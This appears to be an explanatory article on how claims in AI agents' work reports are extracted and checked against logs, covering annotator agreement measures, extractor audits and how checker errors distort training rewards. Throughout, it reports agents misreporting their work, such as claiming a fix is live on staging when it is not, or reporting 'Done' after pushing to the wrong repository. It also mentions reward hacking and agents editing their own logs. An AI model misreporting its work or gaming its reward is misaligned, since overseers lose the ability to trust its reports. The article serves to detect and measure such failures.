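# Measuring Error Rates of Claim Extraction and Evidence Matching for Agent Reports

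## How agent reports are checked claim by claim, and where errors enter

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions, such as editing files, running commands, searching the web and sending messages. When it stops, it usually writes a report of what it did and achieved, and the person who set the task may read little else. The actions also leave a record, which consists of the log of commands and their outputs and the state of files and systems. The report does not always match the record. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the 435 reports they annotated for *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*.

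An agent can fail at a task and report the failure accurately, or finish the task and miscount the files it changed, so testing the finished code doesn't check the report. Checking the report means comparing each claim, or checkable statement, with the record of the agent's work. Software can do this in stages. An extractor, usually another language model, lists the claims. A checker looks up the evidence for each claim and returns a verdict. A formula then turns the verdicts into a score, which developers can use as the reward when training the agent. Any of these stages can fail while the others work properly. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built faulty reward systems by breaking one stage at a time.

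Claim-by-claim checking is older than agent reports. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) split machine-written biographies into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each, and scored each biography by the share of its facts that Wikipedia supports. *OpenFActScore* (2025) kept the same two steps of generating facts and then validating them.

Min and colleagues had to assume that nobody can dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Wikipedia biographies come reasonably close to meeting these assumptions, but an agent's record does not, because it consists of a log and a system whose state changes while the agent works. A test that failed at ten o'clock can pass at eleven, and both results stay in the log. Evidence for a claim about agent work therefore has to match what Yang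 and colleagues call the claim's "object, conditions, and state", meaning the right file or server, under the circumstances the claim describes, in the right version. The assumption that all facts matter equally is also doubtful, since a wrong statement about what is running on a server can do far more damage than a wrong file count.

### A report with one false claim

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to repair an online shop that crashes on orders dated 29 February, and to put the repair on the staging server, a private copy of the site for trying out changes. The agent finishes and writes:

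> The date parser now accepts 29 February. I added four tests, and every test in the date module passes. I installed the date library with npm, which created a lock file. The fix is live on the staging server.

(npm is a program that installs JavaScript packages, and a lock file lists the exact versions it installed.) A careful reader would find six claims here:

1. The date parser accepts 29 February.
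2. The agent added four tests.
3. Every test in the date module passes.
4. The agent installed the date library with npm.
5. The installation created a lock file.
6. The fix is live on the staging server.

The first five claims are true, but the staging claim is false. The agent pushed its change, and a health check on the staging server returned "healthy", but the output of that check shows an older commit (an earlier saved version of the code). The server never restarted with the fix. This example is invented, but Yang and colleagues describe a real session in which the health result behind a "deployed and healthy" report was for an older commit.

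### Listing the claims

A perfect extractor would return the six claims above. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) set three requirements for such a list, and an extractor can fail any of them. If the text is true, every listed claim must also be true (entailment). The list must capture all the verifiable information in the text (coverage). Each claim must keep its meaning when it stands alone (decontextualization).

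The extraction step can list a claim that the report does not make, such as "The agent tested the fix in a browser." If the log contains no browser session, the checker correctly rejects the claim, and the extraction error lowers the report's score.

The extractor can also drop a claim. If it drops the staging claim, the only false statement in the report never reaches the checker. Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, illustrate both failures with the sentence "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." One bad list adds that Babbage was an engineer and a dancer. Another contains only "Charles Babbage was a mathematician", which is true, so the false parts of the sentence, such as the claim that Babbage, who was English, was French, are never checked. Wanner and colleagues point out that the final score then includes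 the extractor's error, but readers attribute it to the model that wrote the text.

A distorted claim is harder to spot, because something like it does appear in the report. Suppose the agent wrote that every test *in the date module* passes, and the log shows two failures in the unrelated payments module. If the extractor shortens the claim to "Every test passes", it turns a true claim into a false one. Distortion can also turn a false claim into a true one. If the report falsely says "The fix is live on the staging server", the extractor may weaken this to "The agent pushed the fix for staging", which is true. Not every lost detail changes the verdict, and Metropolitansky and Larson propose counting missing context as a fault only where restoring it would. In their example, a man supports government regulations in a podcast episode about electric vehicles. If this is shortened to "John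 Smith supports government regulations", a fact-checker may find him opposing regulation of AI or healthcare and mark the claim false.

### Finding the evidence and returning a verdict

For each listed claim, the checker must then find the relevant part of the record, which may be in the log, the final state of the system, or both. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that updates a household budget. The saved budget report puts Amazon spending at $1,147, but the account data the agent retrieved totals $1,832.48. The checker can find this mismatch only by comparing the saved report with the log. The system in that paper grades criteria written for the task, not claims from the agent's own report, but the search problem is much the same. It is also much the same in *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), which uses ordinary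 code to extract what it can from structured log fields and calls a language model only for the rest.

In the staging example, a checker that reads the word "healthy" but ignores the commit beside it has the wrong evidence and will pass the false claim. Wrong evidence can also make a checker reject a true claim. If it uses a test run from before the repair, it will find failures in the date module and reject the claim that every test there passes. Sometimes wrong evidence doesn't change the verdict. Metropolitansky and Larson give the hypothetical claim "Miller has been described as an architect", taken from a sentence about an architect of immigration policy. A search then confirms the claim with a page about a man who designs buildings. A study that counts only wrong verdicts would miss this error.

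The checker can find the right evidence and still misjudge it. A false pass is a verdict that a claim is supported when it is not. Here the checker might see both the push and the older commit number, but still accept the push as proof that the server is running the new code.

The opposite error, a false fail, is rejecting a claim that the evidence supports. The claim about the lock file is prone to this error. The log shows no such file before the installation and shows that npm finished without an error, but the agent never listed the directory afterwards. Because npm normally writes a lock file, a sensible person would accept the claim, but a checker that requires a record of the file itself would reject it. Yang and colleagues' detector made this error on a real report, contradicting their own annotation.

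A checker's errors depend heavily on how it treats claims when it finds no evidence for or against them. Yang and colleagues let their annotators leave such claims unresolved. Sanayei and colleagues' system has only two verdicts, met and unmet, and marks a criterion as unmet if the search budget runs out. This cautious default reduces false passes but increases false fails.

All of these checks assume that the record itself can be trusted. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checks, lists several ways errors can enter, including a wrong or incomplete reference and any access that lets the model being trained alter the checker or its surroundings. For agent reports, the equivalents would be a log with missing commands and an agent that can edit its own log.

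### From verdicts to a reward

The simplest formula scores a report by the share of its listed claims that pass. With no checking errors, the example scores 5 out of 6, or 0.83. Each error on its own changes that score as follows.

| Error | Claims that pass | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 6 | 0.83 |
| Invented claim: a browser test | 5 of 7 | 0.71 |
| Dropped claim: staging | 5 of 5 | 1.00 |
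| Distorted claim, stronger: "Every test passes" | 4 of 6 | 0.67 |
| Distorted claim, weaker: "The agent pushed the fix for staging" | 6 of 6 | 1.00 |
| False pass on the staging claim (from wrong evidence or a misreading) | 6 of 6 | 1.00 |
| False fail on the lock-file claim | 4 of 6 | 0.67 |

The report gets the same perfect score whether the extractor drops the false claim or the checker passes it, so someone looking only at the reward can't tell which component needs improving. A stricter formula, which gives a reward of 1 if every listed claim passes and 0 otherwise, has the same problem because either error turns a deserved 0 into a 1. A study that gives its checker a ready-made list of claims will count the false pass but not the dropped claim, so it will understate the error rate of the whole pipeline.

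Errors can also cancel out. A false pass on the staging claim and a false fail on the lock-file claim together still give the correct score, 5 out of 6. The formula also ignores what the text leaves out, so a writer can raise the score by stating fewer facts. Min and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their own measure, FActScore.

### Two meanings of "false positive"

Papers on these errors use "false positive" in opposite senses. In a detection study, the detector looks for unfaithful claims, so a positive is any claim it flags and a false positive is a true claim it flags. Sanayei and colleagues follow this convention when they score their system with unmet criteria as the positive class.

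In reward studies, a "positive" is an answer that earns the reward. Gupta and Joshi accordingly define a false positive as a reward for an incorrect response and a false negative as the rejection of a correct one. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), a study of faulty reward programs, treats the "silent false positive", a wrong answer that the program accepts, as the dangerous event because it is linked to reward hacking. In reward hacking, a model learns to collect the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The rejected lock-file claim is therefore a false negative in reward studies but a false positive to the other group of researchers.

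"False pass" and "false fail" avoid the clash. The false-pass rate is the share of unfaithful claims that the checker passes, and the false-fail rate is the share of faithful claims that it fails. (One minus both rates is the Youden index, a one-number summary of how informative a checker is.)

### Precision, recall and kappa

Precision is the share of the items a system picks out that are correct. Recall is the share of all the correct items that the system picks out. If an extractor lists five of the six claims in the example and invents two more, the invented claims lower its precision to 5/7, or 0.71, and the missed claim lowers its recall to 5/6, or 0.83.

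Precision and recall can also be measured for a checker, but their values depend on which class counts as positive. Suppose 20 of 100 claims are unfaithful, and the checker flags 18 claims, 15 of them correctly. With unfaithful claims as the positive class, its precision is 15/18 (0.83) and its recall is 15/20 (0.75). Many studies combine the two in the F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is 0.79 here. With faithful claims as the positive class, the same verdicts give a precision of 77/82 (0.94) and a recall of 77/80 (0.96), which makes the checker look much better. The false-pass rate, the share of unfaithful claims that the checker passes, is 5/20 (25%) in both cases. Precision also changes with prevalence, the share of claims that are unfaithful. If only 5 claims in 100 were unfaithful and the checker's error rates on faithful and unfaithful claims stayed the same, about half of its flags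 would be wrong.

All these figures need an answer key, and the key comes from human annotators, who may not agree among themselves. Cohen's kappa measures how far two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives an example in which two obstetricians label 20 fetal heart-rate traces as normal or abnormal. They agree on 17, or 85%. One labels 30% of the traces abnormal and the other 45%, so if each had labelled at random at those rates, they would have agreed on average on 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.52, or 52%. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.69, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

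Correcting agreement for chance matters most when one label is rare, as unfaithful claims often are. If two annotators each mark 5 claims in 100 as unfaithful, but only one claim is marked by both, they agree on 92 of the 100. They would be expected to agree on 90.5 by chance alone, so kappa is only 0.16.

### How training uses the reward

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model, called the policy, to make behaviour with a high reward more likely. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, the policy attempts the same task several times. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Attempts with values above zero become more likely and those below zero less likely, so only the comparison within the group counts. According to the textbook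 *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this is why GRPO often draws far more samples per task than older methods. Suppose four attempts at the 29 February repair end in equally accurate reports, each with five true claims and the false one about staging. A pipeline without errors gives all four a reward of 0.83, so every difference from the average is zero and the group provides no training signal. But if the checker makes a false pass on one report and a false fail on another, the rewards become 1.00, 0.67, 0.83 and 0.83, and the adjusted values are about +1.4, −1.4, 0 and 0. Training then makes the first report more likely and the second less likely, although the two are equally accurate.

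## Annotation studies: do people agree on what the claims are?

To count the claims an extractor invents or drops, researchers compare its output with a correct list, which they usually ask people to write. One careful reader found six claims in the 29 February report, but another might find five or eight. If two people working separately write very different lists, an extractor whose output differs from one of them hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

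### Why kappa needs a fixed set of items

Cohen's kappa compares two people's labels for the same items. The two obstetricians in the earlier example labeled the same 20 heart-rate traces, so each trace fell into one of four groups: both called it abnormal, only the first did, only the second did, or neither did. Two annotators who each write a list of claims don't start from a shared set of items. We can count the claims on both lists (a), only on the first (b) and only on the second (c), but we can't count the fourth group (d), which would hold everything both annotators considered and left out.

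For two annotators and two labels, kappa works out as

κ = 2(ad − bc) / [(a + b)(b + d) + (a + c)(c + d)]

so the result depends on d. Suppose one list has six claims, the other has five, and four appear on both (a = 4, b = 2, c = 1). If d is 0, kappa is −0.24. If d is 10 it is 0.60, and if d is 100 it is 0.71. As d grows, kappa approaches 2a / (2a + b + c), which is 0.73 here and doesn't involve d at all. That limit is the F1 score of one list measured against the other, which is a good reason to use F1 instead.

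Krippendorff's alpha, another standard agreement measure, has the same problem. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, describes it as a measure for "predefined units of analysis or items". Campos, Sequeira and colleagues (2026) didn't use it for *ClaimPT*, a collection of 1,308 Portuguese news articles with marked claims. They explain that when only one annotator marks a claim, counting "no annotation" as the other's label distorts the result, and leaving the case out hides the disagreement.

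One way around this is to treat each sentence as an item. For *Can AI Validate Science?* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models connect scientific claims with their evidence, two annotators marked claims and evidence in 30 papers. Every sentence then counted as either tagged or untagged, which supplies the missing d. Kappa was 0.66 for claims and 0.30 for evidence. Evidence makes up less than 0.3% of the text, and when tagged sentences are that rare, d is so large that kappa is practically equal to F1. The 0.30 therefore means that the two annotators mostly tagged different sentences as evidence. The paper instead attributes the low score to the high chance agreement that this rarity produces. Tagging sentences also hides how many claims each one contains. "I added four tests, and every test in the date module passes" is one tagged sentence whether a reader finds one claim in it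 or two.

### Matching two lists

The usual alternative is to pair up the claims that match. If annotator A lists n_A claims, annotator B lists n_B, and m pairs match, then B's list has a precision of m/n_B and a recall of m/n_A when A's list is the answer key. Combining the two gives

F1 = 2m / (n_A + n_B)

Swapping the annotators swaps precision and recall but leaves F1 unchanged, so neither annotator's list has to be treated as the correct one. With three annotators, researchers can average F1 over the three pairs, as *Identification of Rhetorical Roles of Sentences in Indian Legal Judgments* (2019) does. Some studies also report the Jaccard index, m / (n_A + n_B − m), which is lower than F1 unless the lists match completely or not at all. An F1 of 0.50 corresponds to a Jaccard index of 0.33.

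All of this depends on what counts as a match. Take one sentence from the example report: "I installed the date library with npm, which created a lock file." Annotator A finds two claims in it:

- A1. The agent installed the date library with npm.
- A2. The installation created a lock file.

Annotator B finds three:

- B1. The agent installed the date library.
- B2. The agent used npm for the installation.
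- B3. The installation created a lock file.

The two annotators have understood the sentence in the same way. Their agreement score can still be almost anything:

| Matching rule | What matches | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| One to one, and the meaning must be identical | A2 with B3 | 2 × 1 / 5 = 0.40 |
| One to one, and the main content must be the same | A1 with B1, A2 with B3 | 2 × 2 / 5 = 0.80 |
| A claim matches if the other list, taken as a whole, implies it | All five claims | 1.00 |

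The first rule treats a difference in how finely people split a sentence as a disagreement about what the sentence says. The third rule ignores splitting, which is lenient because splitting affects the reward. If the agent had actually used a different installer, one of A's two claims would be false and one of B's three, so the same sentence would score 0.50 with A's list and 0.67 with B's. An F1 score for claim lists means little without its matching rule, and scores from studies with different rules can't be compared directly.

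### Measuring boundaries and shared content

A second family of measures avoids pairing and looks at where in the text each claim sits. Krippendorff (2014), in *Agreement when Unitizing and Coding Finite Continua*, treats a text as a continuous line, which each annotator cuts into units and gaps. His alpha for this task keeps the general form of his other alphas,

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the disagreement observed and D_e is the disagreement that chance would produce. In the original version of the measure, two overlapping units, one from each annotator, add

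δ² = (start_A − start_B)² + (end_A − end_B)²

to the disagreement, and a unit that falls entirely inside the other person's gap adds the square of its length. In the npm sentence, A1 covers words 1 to 7, while B cuts that stretch into words 1 to 5 and words 6 to 7. Comparing A1 with B1 adds 0² + 2² = 4, and comparing A1 with B2 adds 5² + 0² = 25. The lock-file claim has the same boundaries on both lists and adds nothing. A different split therefore costs something, but the cost depends on how far apart the boundaries are. Krippendorff, Mathet and Bouvry (2016), in *On the reliability of unitizing textual continua*, developed the approach further.

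This works well when people highlight passages. It fits claim lists less well, because a claim that has to stand alone often includes words from elsewhere in the text. B2 needs the verb from B1, and a claim that begins "It also" needs a noun from an earlier sentence. Someone has to match each rewritten claim to a stretch of text before the formula applies, and people can disagree about that match too.

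The Pyramid method, which Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau introduced in 2004 for scoring summaries, starts from the idea that there is no single correct list. Several people each write a summary of the same material. An annotator then groups the statements that mean the same thing into content units, whatever their wording, and gives each unit a weight equal to the number of people who included it. A new summary scores

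(sum of the weights of its units) / (largest sum possible with the same number of units)

Suppose three people list the claims in the example report. All three include the parser, the passing tests and the staging server (weight 3 each), two include the four added tests and the npm installation (weight 2 each), and one includes the lock file (weight 1). An extractor that lists the parser, the passing tests, the added tests and the lock file scores 3 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 9. The four highest-weighted claims would score 3 + 3 + 3 + 2 = 11, so the extractor's final score is 9 / 11 = 0.82.

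That extractor misses the staging claim, the only false one in the report, but still gets a respectable score. An extractor that listed only the parser claim would get a perfect score. The method therefore needs a separate measure of coverage. Its weights also mean something different for claims than for summaries. A high weight suggests importance in a summary, because people who write summaries choose what matters. But people who list claims are supposed to list all of them, so a low weight may only mean that a claim is easy to overlook.

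### How closely human lists agree

Published agreement scores range from about 0.3 to almost 1. In the Portuguese news study, two trained annotators marked claims in each article. Campos and colleagues matched the annotators' passages one to one, allowing the boundaries to differ by up to four characters, and got an F1 of 0.50. They report that earlier work on finding claims typically falls between 0.3 and 0.5. For *Structured Claim-Level Discourse Representations for Dense Health Narratives* (Nilizadeh, Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues, 2026), two annotators worked through transcripts of 60 short health videos. Their F1 was 0.93 for picking out the relevant statements, and they agreed 92% of the time on how to break statements into single claims. Annotating the 1,191 claims took around 400 person-hours, including the time spent settling disagreements.

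The matching rules may explain some of this gap, but the instructions probably explain more. The news annotators had to decide whether a quoted statement was of public interest and whether its speaker was a source a journalist would check. Statements from bodies such as the World Health Organization were exempt, and the annotators applied that exemption inconsistently. Even so, restricting the comparison to text that both had annotated raised F1 only to 0.54. The video annotators mainly had to decide whether a statement was about the health topic. People seem to agree fairly well on how to split a statement once they know it should be included, but much less well on which statements to include. Anyone writing instructions for agent reports would do well to define first which statements to include, for example by asking for every statement that the log or the final files could confirm or refute.

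The highest agreement comes from a task with an unusually clear rule. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, built a benchmark that measures how often language models make unsupported claims in conversations of several turns. The models must cite a source for each factual claim. An extractor lists the cited claims, and a checker finds each source online, reads the full text where it can, and decides whether the source exists and whether it supports the claim. To test this pipeline, two postgraduate students independently listed and judged the claims in ten answers to research questions, which took about ten hours. Fan and colleagues then compared the students' lists with the extractor's 128 claims and checked the differences themselves:

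| Who listed the claim | Number |
|---|---|
| Both students and the extractor | 120 |
| One student and the extractor | 4 |
| Only the extractor, and the claim was valid | 3 |
| Only the extractor, and the claim was not valid | 1 |
| One or both students, but not the extractor | 0 |

From these counts, the F1 between the two students is about 0.98.

### A human list is not a complete answer key

Even with agreement that high, the students' lists make a poor answer key. If a researcher had accepted only the 120 claims that both students found, eight of the extractor's claims would have looked invented, when only one was. If the researcher had accepted any claim that at least one student found, four would still have looked invented, though three of those were valid claims that both students had overlooked.

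High agreement is also a misleading guide to how many claims are missing. Given the four claims missed by one student, the expected number missed by both would have been at most about 0.03 if their oversights had been independent. The extractor found three. Two people tend to overlook the same inconspicuous claims, so a second annotator catches fewer of the first one's omissions than the agreement score suggests. When an audit scores an extractor against a source text, someone therefore needs to recheck every claim that only the extractor listed.

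This evidence is thin. It covers ten answers in one subject, and the people who resolved the disagreements had built the extractor. The answers also had citations, which show where the claims are, while agent reports usually have none. The zero in the last row means only that the extractor found everything the students found, and nobody knows what all three missed.

The same two students also judged whether each source supported its claim. On the claims that both had listed, they agreed 92.5% of the time, and the automatic checker matched their consensus 87.9% of the time. On whether the cited source existed and matched the details in the citation, the figures were 93.5% and 97.0%. These are raw percentages, without kappa's correction for chance. In a separate check on legal questions, one person reviewed 100 of the checker's decisions and agreed with 86% of them on support and 94% on the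 reference.

Most disagreements about support were over how strictly to judge it. In one case, an answer cited a book by the psychologist Carol Dweck for the idea that teachers should respond to a struggling student with guiding questions, and gave sample questions for a physics class. The checker rejected the claim because the book doesn't contain those questions, while the students accepted it as a fair paraphrase. The extractor contributed to this dispute by combining the general advice and the sample questions in one claim. If it had separated them, the advice could have passed and the questions failed, which might have left little to disagree about.

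*What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2026) suggests that omissions are hard to judge even for people looking for them. The study measured how varied the claims in language models' answers are, using an extractor that broke the answers into claims three sentences at a time. Two annotators rated the quality of 100 extracted claims from 1 to 5 and counted the relevant claims missing from 100 lists of extracted claims. Their quality ratings correlated at 0.74, but their counts of missing claims correlated at only 0.58.

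We would expect annotators to agree less about missing claims than about claim quality. Rating quality involves reading the claims listed, but counting missing claims requires annotators to make their own list and compare the two, so disagreements about what counts as a claim affect the count. Still, the gap between the two correlations is not firmly established. With 100 items each, the rough 95% intervals overlap, running from 0.64 to 0.82 for quality and from 0.43 to 0.70 for missing claims. Missing claims were also rare (0.06 to 0.25 per list on average, depending on the extractor's instructions, according to an automatic judge), and correlations tend to be lower when most values are zero. Correlation can also overstate agreement, because an annotator who always counted one more missing claim than a colleague would correlate perfectly with that colleague.

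Wright and colleagues chose the instructions that gave the highest claim quality, although another version dropped far fewer claims. This suited their purpose because they later discarded many claims to make samples comparable. The same choice would be risky for checking agent reports, because the dropped claims may include false ones.

### Agreement computed only on matched claims

Many studies report a high kappa for claim labels but calculate it only on the claims that both annotators listed, which leaves out disagreement about what the claims are. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, shows how large that disagreement can be. Two coders independently read 98 sources and listed every distinct attack they found. One listed 280 and the other 251, but only 164 of the 367 different attacks appeared on both lists. The coders then assigned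 each attack to one of eight classes. On the 159 shared attacks with a complete class from both coders, they agreed 78.6% of the time, for a kappa of 0.75.

Truong-Le and colleagues report a kappa of 0.75, but they state that their agreement figures don't cover the discovery of attacks or decisions about splitting and merging them. One coder listed 280 attacks and the other 251, with 164 in common, which gives an F1 of 2 × 164 / (280 + 251) = 0.62. More than half of the 367 distinct attacks appeared on one list only, and the coders both listed and identically classified just 125 (34%). The lists of safeguards overlapped less, with 412 from one coder, 218 from the other and 172 in common, which gives an F1 of 0.55.

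Some of the unmatched entries are probably not real disagreements. If one coder counted malicious instructions in web pages and in emails as two attacks and the other counted them as one, their lists would differ even though both had read the same passage. But leaving out unmatched entries probably makes the remaining labels look more reliable than they are, because the items both coders notice are likely to be the clearer ones. The news study's figures for who made a claim and when have the same limitation, since they cover only claims that both annotators marked. F1 was 0.80 for who made the claim and 0.93 for when, compared with 0.50 for finding the claim.

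When only one annotator records a claim, the other may also have overlooked the sentence, or may have read it and rejected the claim. In *A Distant Supervision Corpus for Extracting Biomedical Relationships* (2022), curators recorded links between chemicals, diseases and genes in scientific texts. Their software suggested some links from an existing database and left them to find others, and agreement was higher on the suggested links.

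That result suggests adding a second round of annotation. After two annotators independently list the claims in a report, a researcher can merge the lists, add the extractor's claims, and ask both annotators whether the report makes each one. The first round gives an F1 for agreement on finding claims. The second round has a fixed set of items, so kappa can be used again, and it separates claims that an annotator overlooked from claims that an annotator rejected. The researcher should hide the origin of each claim in the second round, because annotators may otherwise defend their own lists.

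### No independent lists for agent reports

A search found no studies in which people independently list the claims in agent reports. The closest is Yang and colleagues' study of coding agents, in which one author annotated the claims in 435 reports and another verified the annotations. The verifier could correct mistakes but started from the first author's list, so the procedure doesn't show how much a second, independent list would have differed. Two authors independently classified the errors in a separate set of claims, with an average kappa of 0.76 across eleven types of error, but those claims were fixed beforehand because users had already challenged them. The test of the study's automatic detector is also limited to a fixed list, since it measures whether the detector raised an alarm on each annotated claim and doesn't score alarms about anything else.

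Agent reports also contain statements that would be hard to annotate consistently under any instructions. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed its work to the wrong repository and reported "Done". One annotator might list a single claim, that the agent finished the task, while another might list a claim for each thing the user had asked for. Only one of those separate claims would be false. In another case, an agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and told the user that it "should start normally". It hung on the next try. Annotators could reasonably differ on whether "should" makes this a prediction or a claim about the work. The treatment of broad assurances matters a great deal because overstated completeness was the most common type of error among the claims users had challenged (110 of 339).

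## Audits of extractors: invented, distorted and dropped claims

Careful people can write different claim lists for the same text, so an audit usually starts from the extractor's own list. Annotators compare the list with the source text and mark whether the text makes each claim, which gives precision. They then search the text for claims the list missed, which gives recall.

Suppose an extractor returns this list for the 29 February report:

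1. The date parser accepts 29 February.
2. The agent added four tests.
3. Every test passes.
4. The agent installed the date library with npm.
5. The agent tested the fix in a browser.

An annotator would accept claims 1, 2 and 4. Claim 3 is distorted, because the report mentions only tests in the date module, and claim 5 is invented. Precision is therefore 3/5, or 0.60. Searching the report carefully, the annotator would also find three claims with no correct counterpart on the list: the date-module tests pass, the installation created a lock file, and the fix is live on staging. Recall is therefore 3/6, or 0.50.

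If the annotator overlooks the lock file, measured recall rises to 3/5. Any omission the annotator misses raises measured recall, so it is closer to an upper limit than to an estimate. Annotator mistakes can raise or lower measured precision, so they partly cancel out.

Searching for missing claims is also harder than judging the listed ones, because annotators have to draw up their own list, at least mentally. Reading the extractor's list first may not help, since it suggests one way of dividing up the text. Auditors can measure how well annotators search by secretly deleting some correct claims from the lists. If annotators notice only eight of every ten deleted claims, they have probably missed about a fifth of the real omissions too.

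### What human auditors have found

*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) studies how confident one can be in each claim of a long answer. The researchers used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to extract the claims, and two of them checked its output on 15 answers about people, chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Of the 410 extracted claims, 409 (99.8%) were faithful to the answer. Thirteen of the 410 (3.2%) were accurate but made no sense alone, though the extractor was supposed to replace words such as "he" with names. The two checkers found only three missing claims, so recall was about 99.3%.

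These figures are very good, but each answer had about 27 claims, so the 17 faults still come to slightly more than one per answer. Most of the faults probably wouldn't change a verdict.

Extraction was somewhat less accurate on medical text. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.1 split conclusions about treatments into single facts. Further steps filled in missing references, comparisons and conditions, and removed irrelevant or repeated facts. Two doctors then rated 469 facts from 200 sentences and judged 96.4% faithful and 96.0% complete. A fact such as "The drug lowered blood pressure" would be incomplete if the original sentence compared the drug with a placebo and was only about older patients.

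The doctors found that the facts covered everything in 98% of the 180 sentences, which leaves four with something missing. If each of the four lacked one fact, recall would be about 99%, much the same as in Bouchard and colleagues' audit. However, only one doctor rated each sentence, so a single oversight could hide an omission. The doctors also found repeated facts in 9.5% of sentences. Repetition changes any score based on the share of claims that pass. For example, listing the parser claim twice would raise the example report's score from 5/6 to 6/7.

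Earlier extractors dropped more claims. In *RefChecker*, Hu, Ru and colleagues (2024) had people check three extractors on 30 samples. Precision and recall were 98.2% and 92.2% for GPT-4, 97.4% and 94.5% for Claude 2, and 87.6% and 85.5% for Mixtral, a smaller open model. Better models probably explain much of the improvement since then, but the format has changed too. RefChecker reduces each claim to a subject, a relation and an object, which leaves little room for dates or conditions. Hu and colleagues give the example of "Trump, president of, US", which was true in 2018 and false in 2022.

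Error rates per claim also depend on how finely an extractor splits the text. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, trained a small model to extract claims and compared it with other extractors in six test settings. On average, their model listed 8.1 claims per text, the FActScore prompt listed 22.9, and DyDecomp, which splits a text only when this seems to help the checker, listed 1.7. One invented claim per text would give the trained model an error rate of 12% and the FActScore prompt an error rate of 4%.

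Human evaluators gave the trained model's claims high scores on every quality criterion, but the pipeline's final verdicts were much weaker. Their macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported texts) was 71.75%, compared with 65.51% for claims from the FActScore prompt. Better claims therefore raised macro-F1 by about six points, but many errors remained, and most of them probably came from the evidence search or the checker.

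The training reward in this study illustrates how easily dropped claims are overlooked. A judging model scored each listed claim against a checklist that covered missing qualifiers and unfounded additions but had no item for missing claims. Dropping a claim could lower the reward only by changing the verdict on the whole text, so the extractor could omit half the claims in a true text without losing any reward.

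### Automatic audits: Claimify and its rivals

People can check a few hundred claims, but a comparison of several extractors produces tens of thousands. Metropolitansky and Larson built an automatic measure for each of their three requirements for a claim list: entailment, coverage and decontextualization. They also built an extractor, Claimify, which processes each sentence of a text in three stages. It first removes unverifiable content, such as opinions and advice. Next it tries to resolve any ambiguity from the context, and discards the whole sentence if it can't. Finally, it splits what is left into claims that can stand alone.

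Metropolitansky and Larson ran Claimify and three earlier extractors, VeriScore, SAFE and DnD, on 396 long answers from Microsoft's Copilot. The answers contained 6,490 sentences, from which the four extractors produced more than 73,000 claims. In the main experiment, all four extractors used GPT-4o, which was also the judge.

For entailment, GPT-4o receives the claim, its source sentence, the surrounding text and the user's question, and classifies whether the claim follows. The two researchers labeled 80 claims, and their labels differed from GPT-4o's on five. They had first tried a standard entailment classifier, a smaller model that predicts whether one text follows from another. Its labels differed from theirs on 32 of the 80 claims when it received only the source sentence, and on 12 when it also received the context.

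Five disagreements in 80 is a lot compared with the error rates the judge has to measure. In three of the five cases, GPT-4o accepted a claim that the text didn't support. Those three cases are almost 4% of the sample, while GPT-4o judged only 1% of Claimify's claims to be unsupported. Claimify's true error rate could be several times higher, but the sample mixes all four extractors and is far too small to correct the figure.

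#### Counting what is missing

To measure coverage, a model breaks each sentence into separate pieces of information, called elements, and labels each as verifiable or unverifiable. It then checks whether the extracted claims state or imply each element. A verifiable element counts as dropped if they do neither. An unverifiable element counts as an error only if a claim states it outright.

Metropolitansky and Larson use the example "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes." The two numbers are verifiable, but "iconic" is an opinion. An extractor that lists "The American flag is iconic" and "The American flag has numerous stars and stripes" makes three errors, because it includes the opinion and loses both numbers. A cruder measure, based only on whether the extractor found any claim in the sentence, would give it a perfect score. The difference matters for agent reports, where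 an extractor could similarly reduce "The agent added four tests" to "The agent added tests."

The main results with GPT-4o were as follows. The last column belongs to the third measure, explained below, and uses Bing to find evidence.

| Extractor | Claims that follow from the text | Verifiable elements covered | Unverifiable elements not stated | Acceptable loss of context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
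| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 80.5% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% | 79.3% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% | 78.7% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% | 78.6% |

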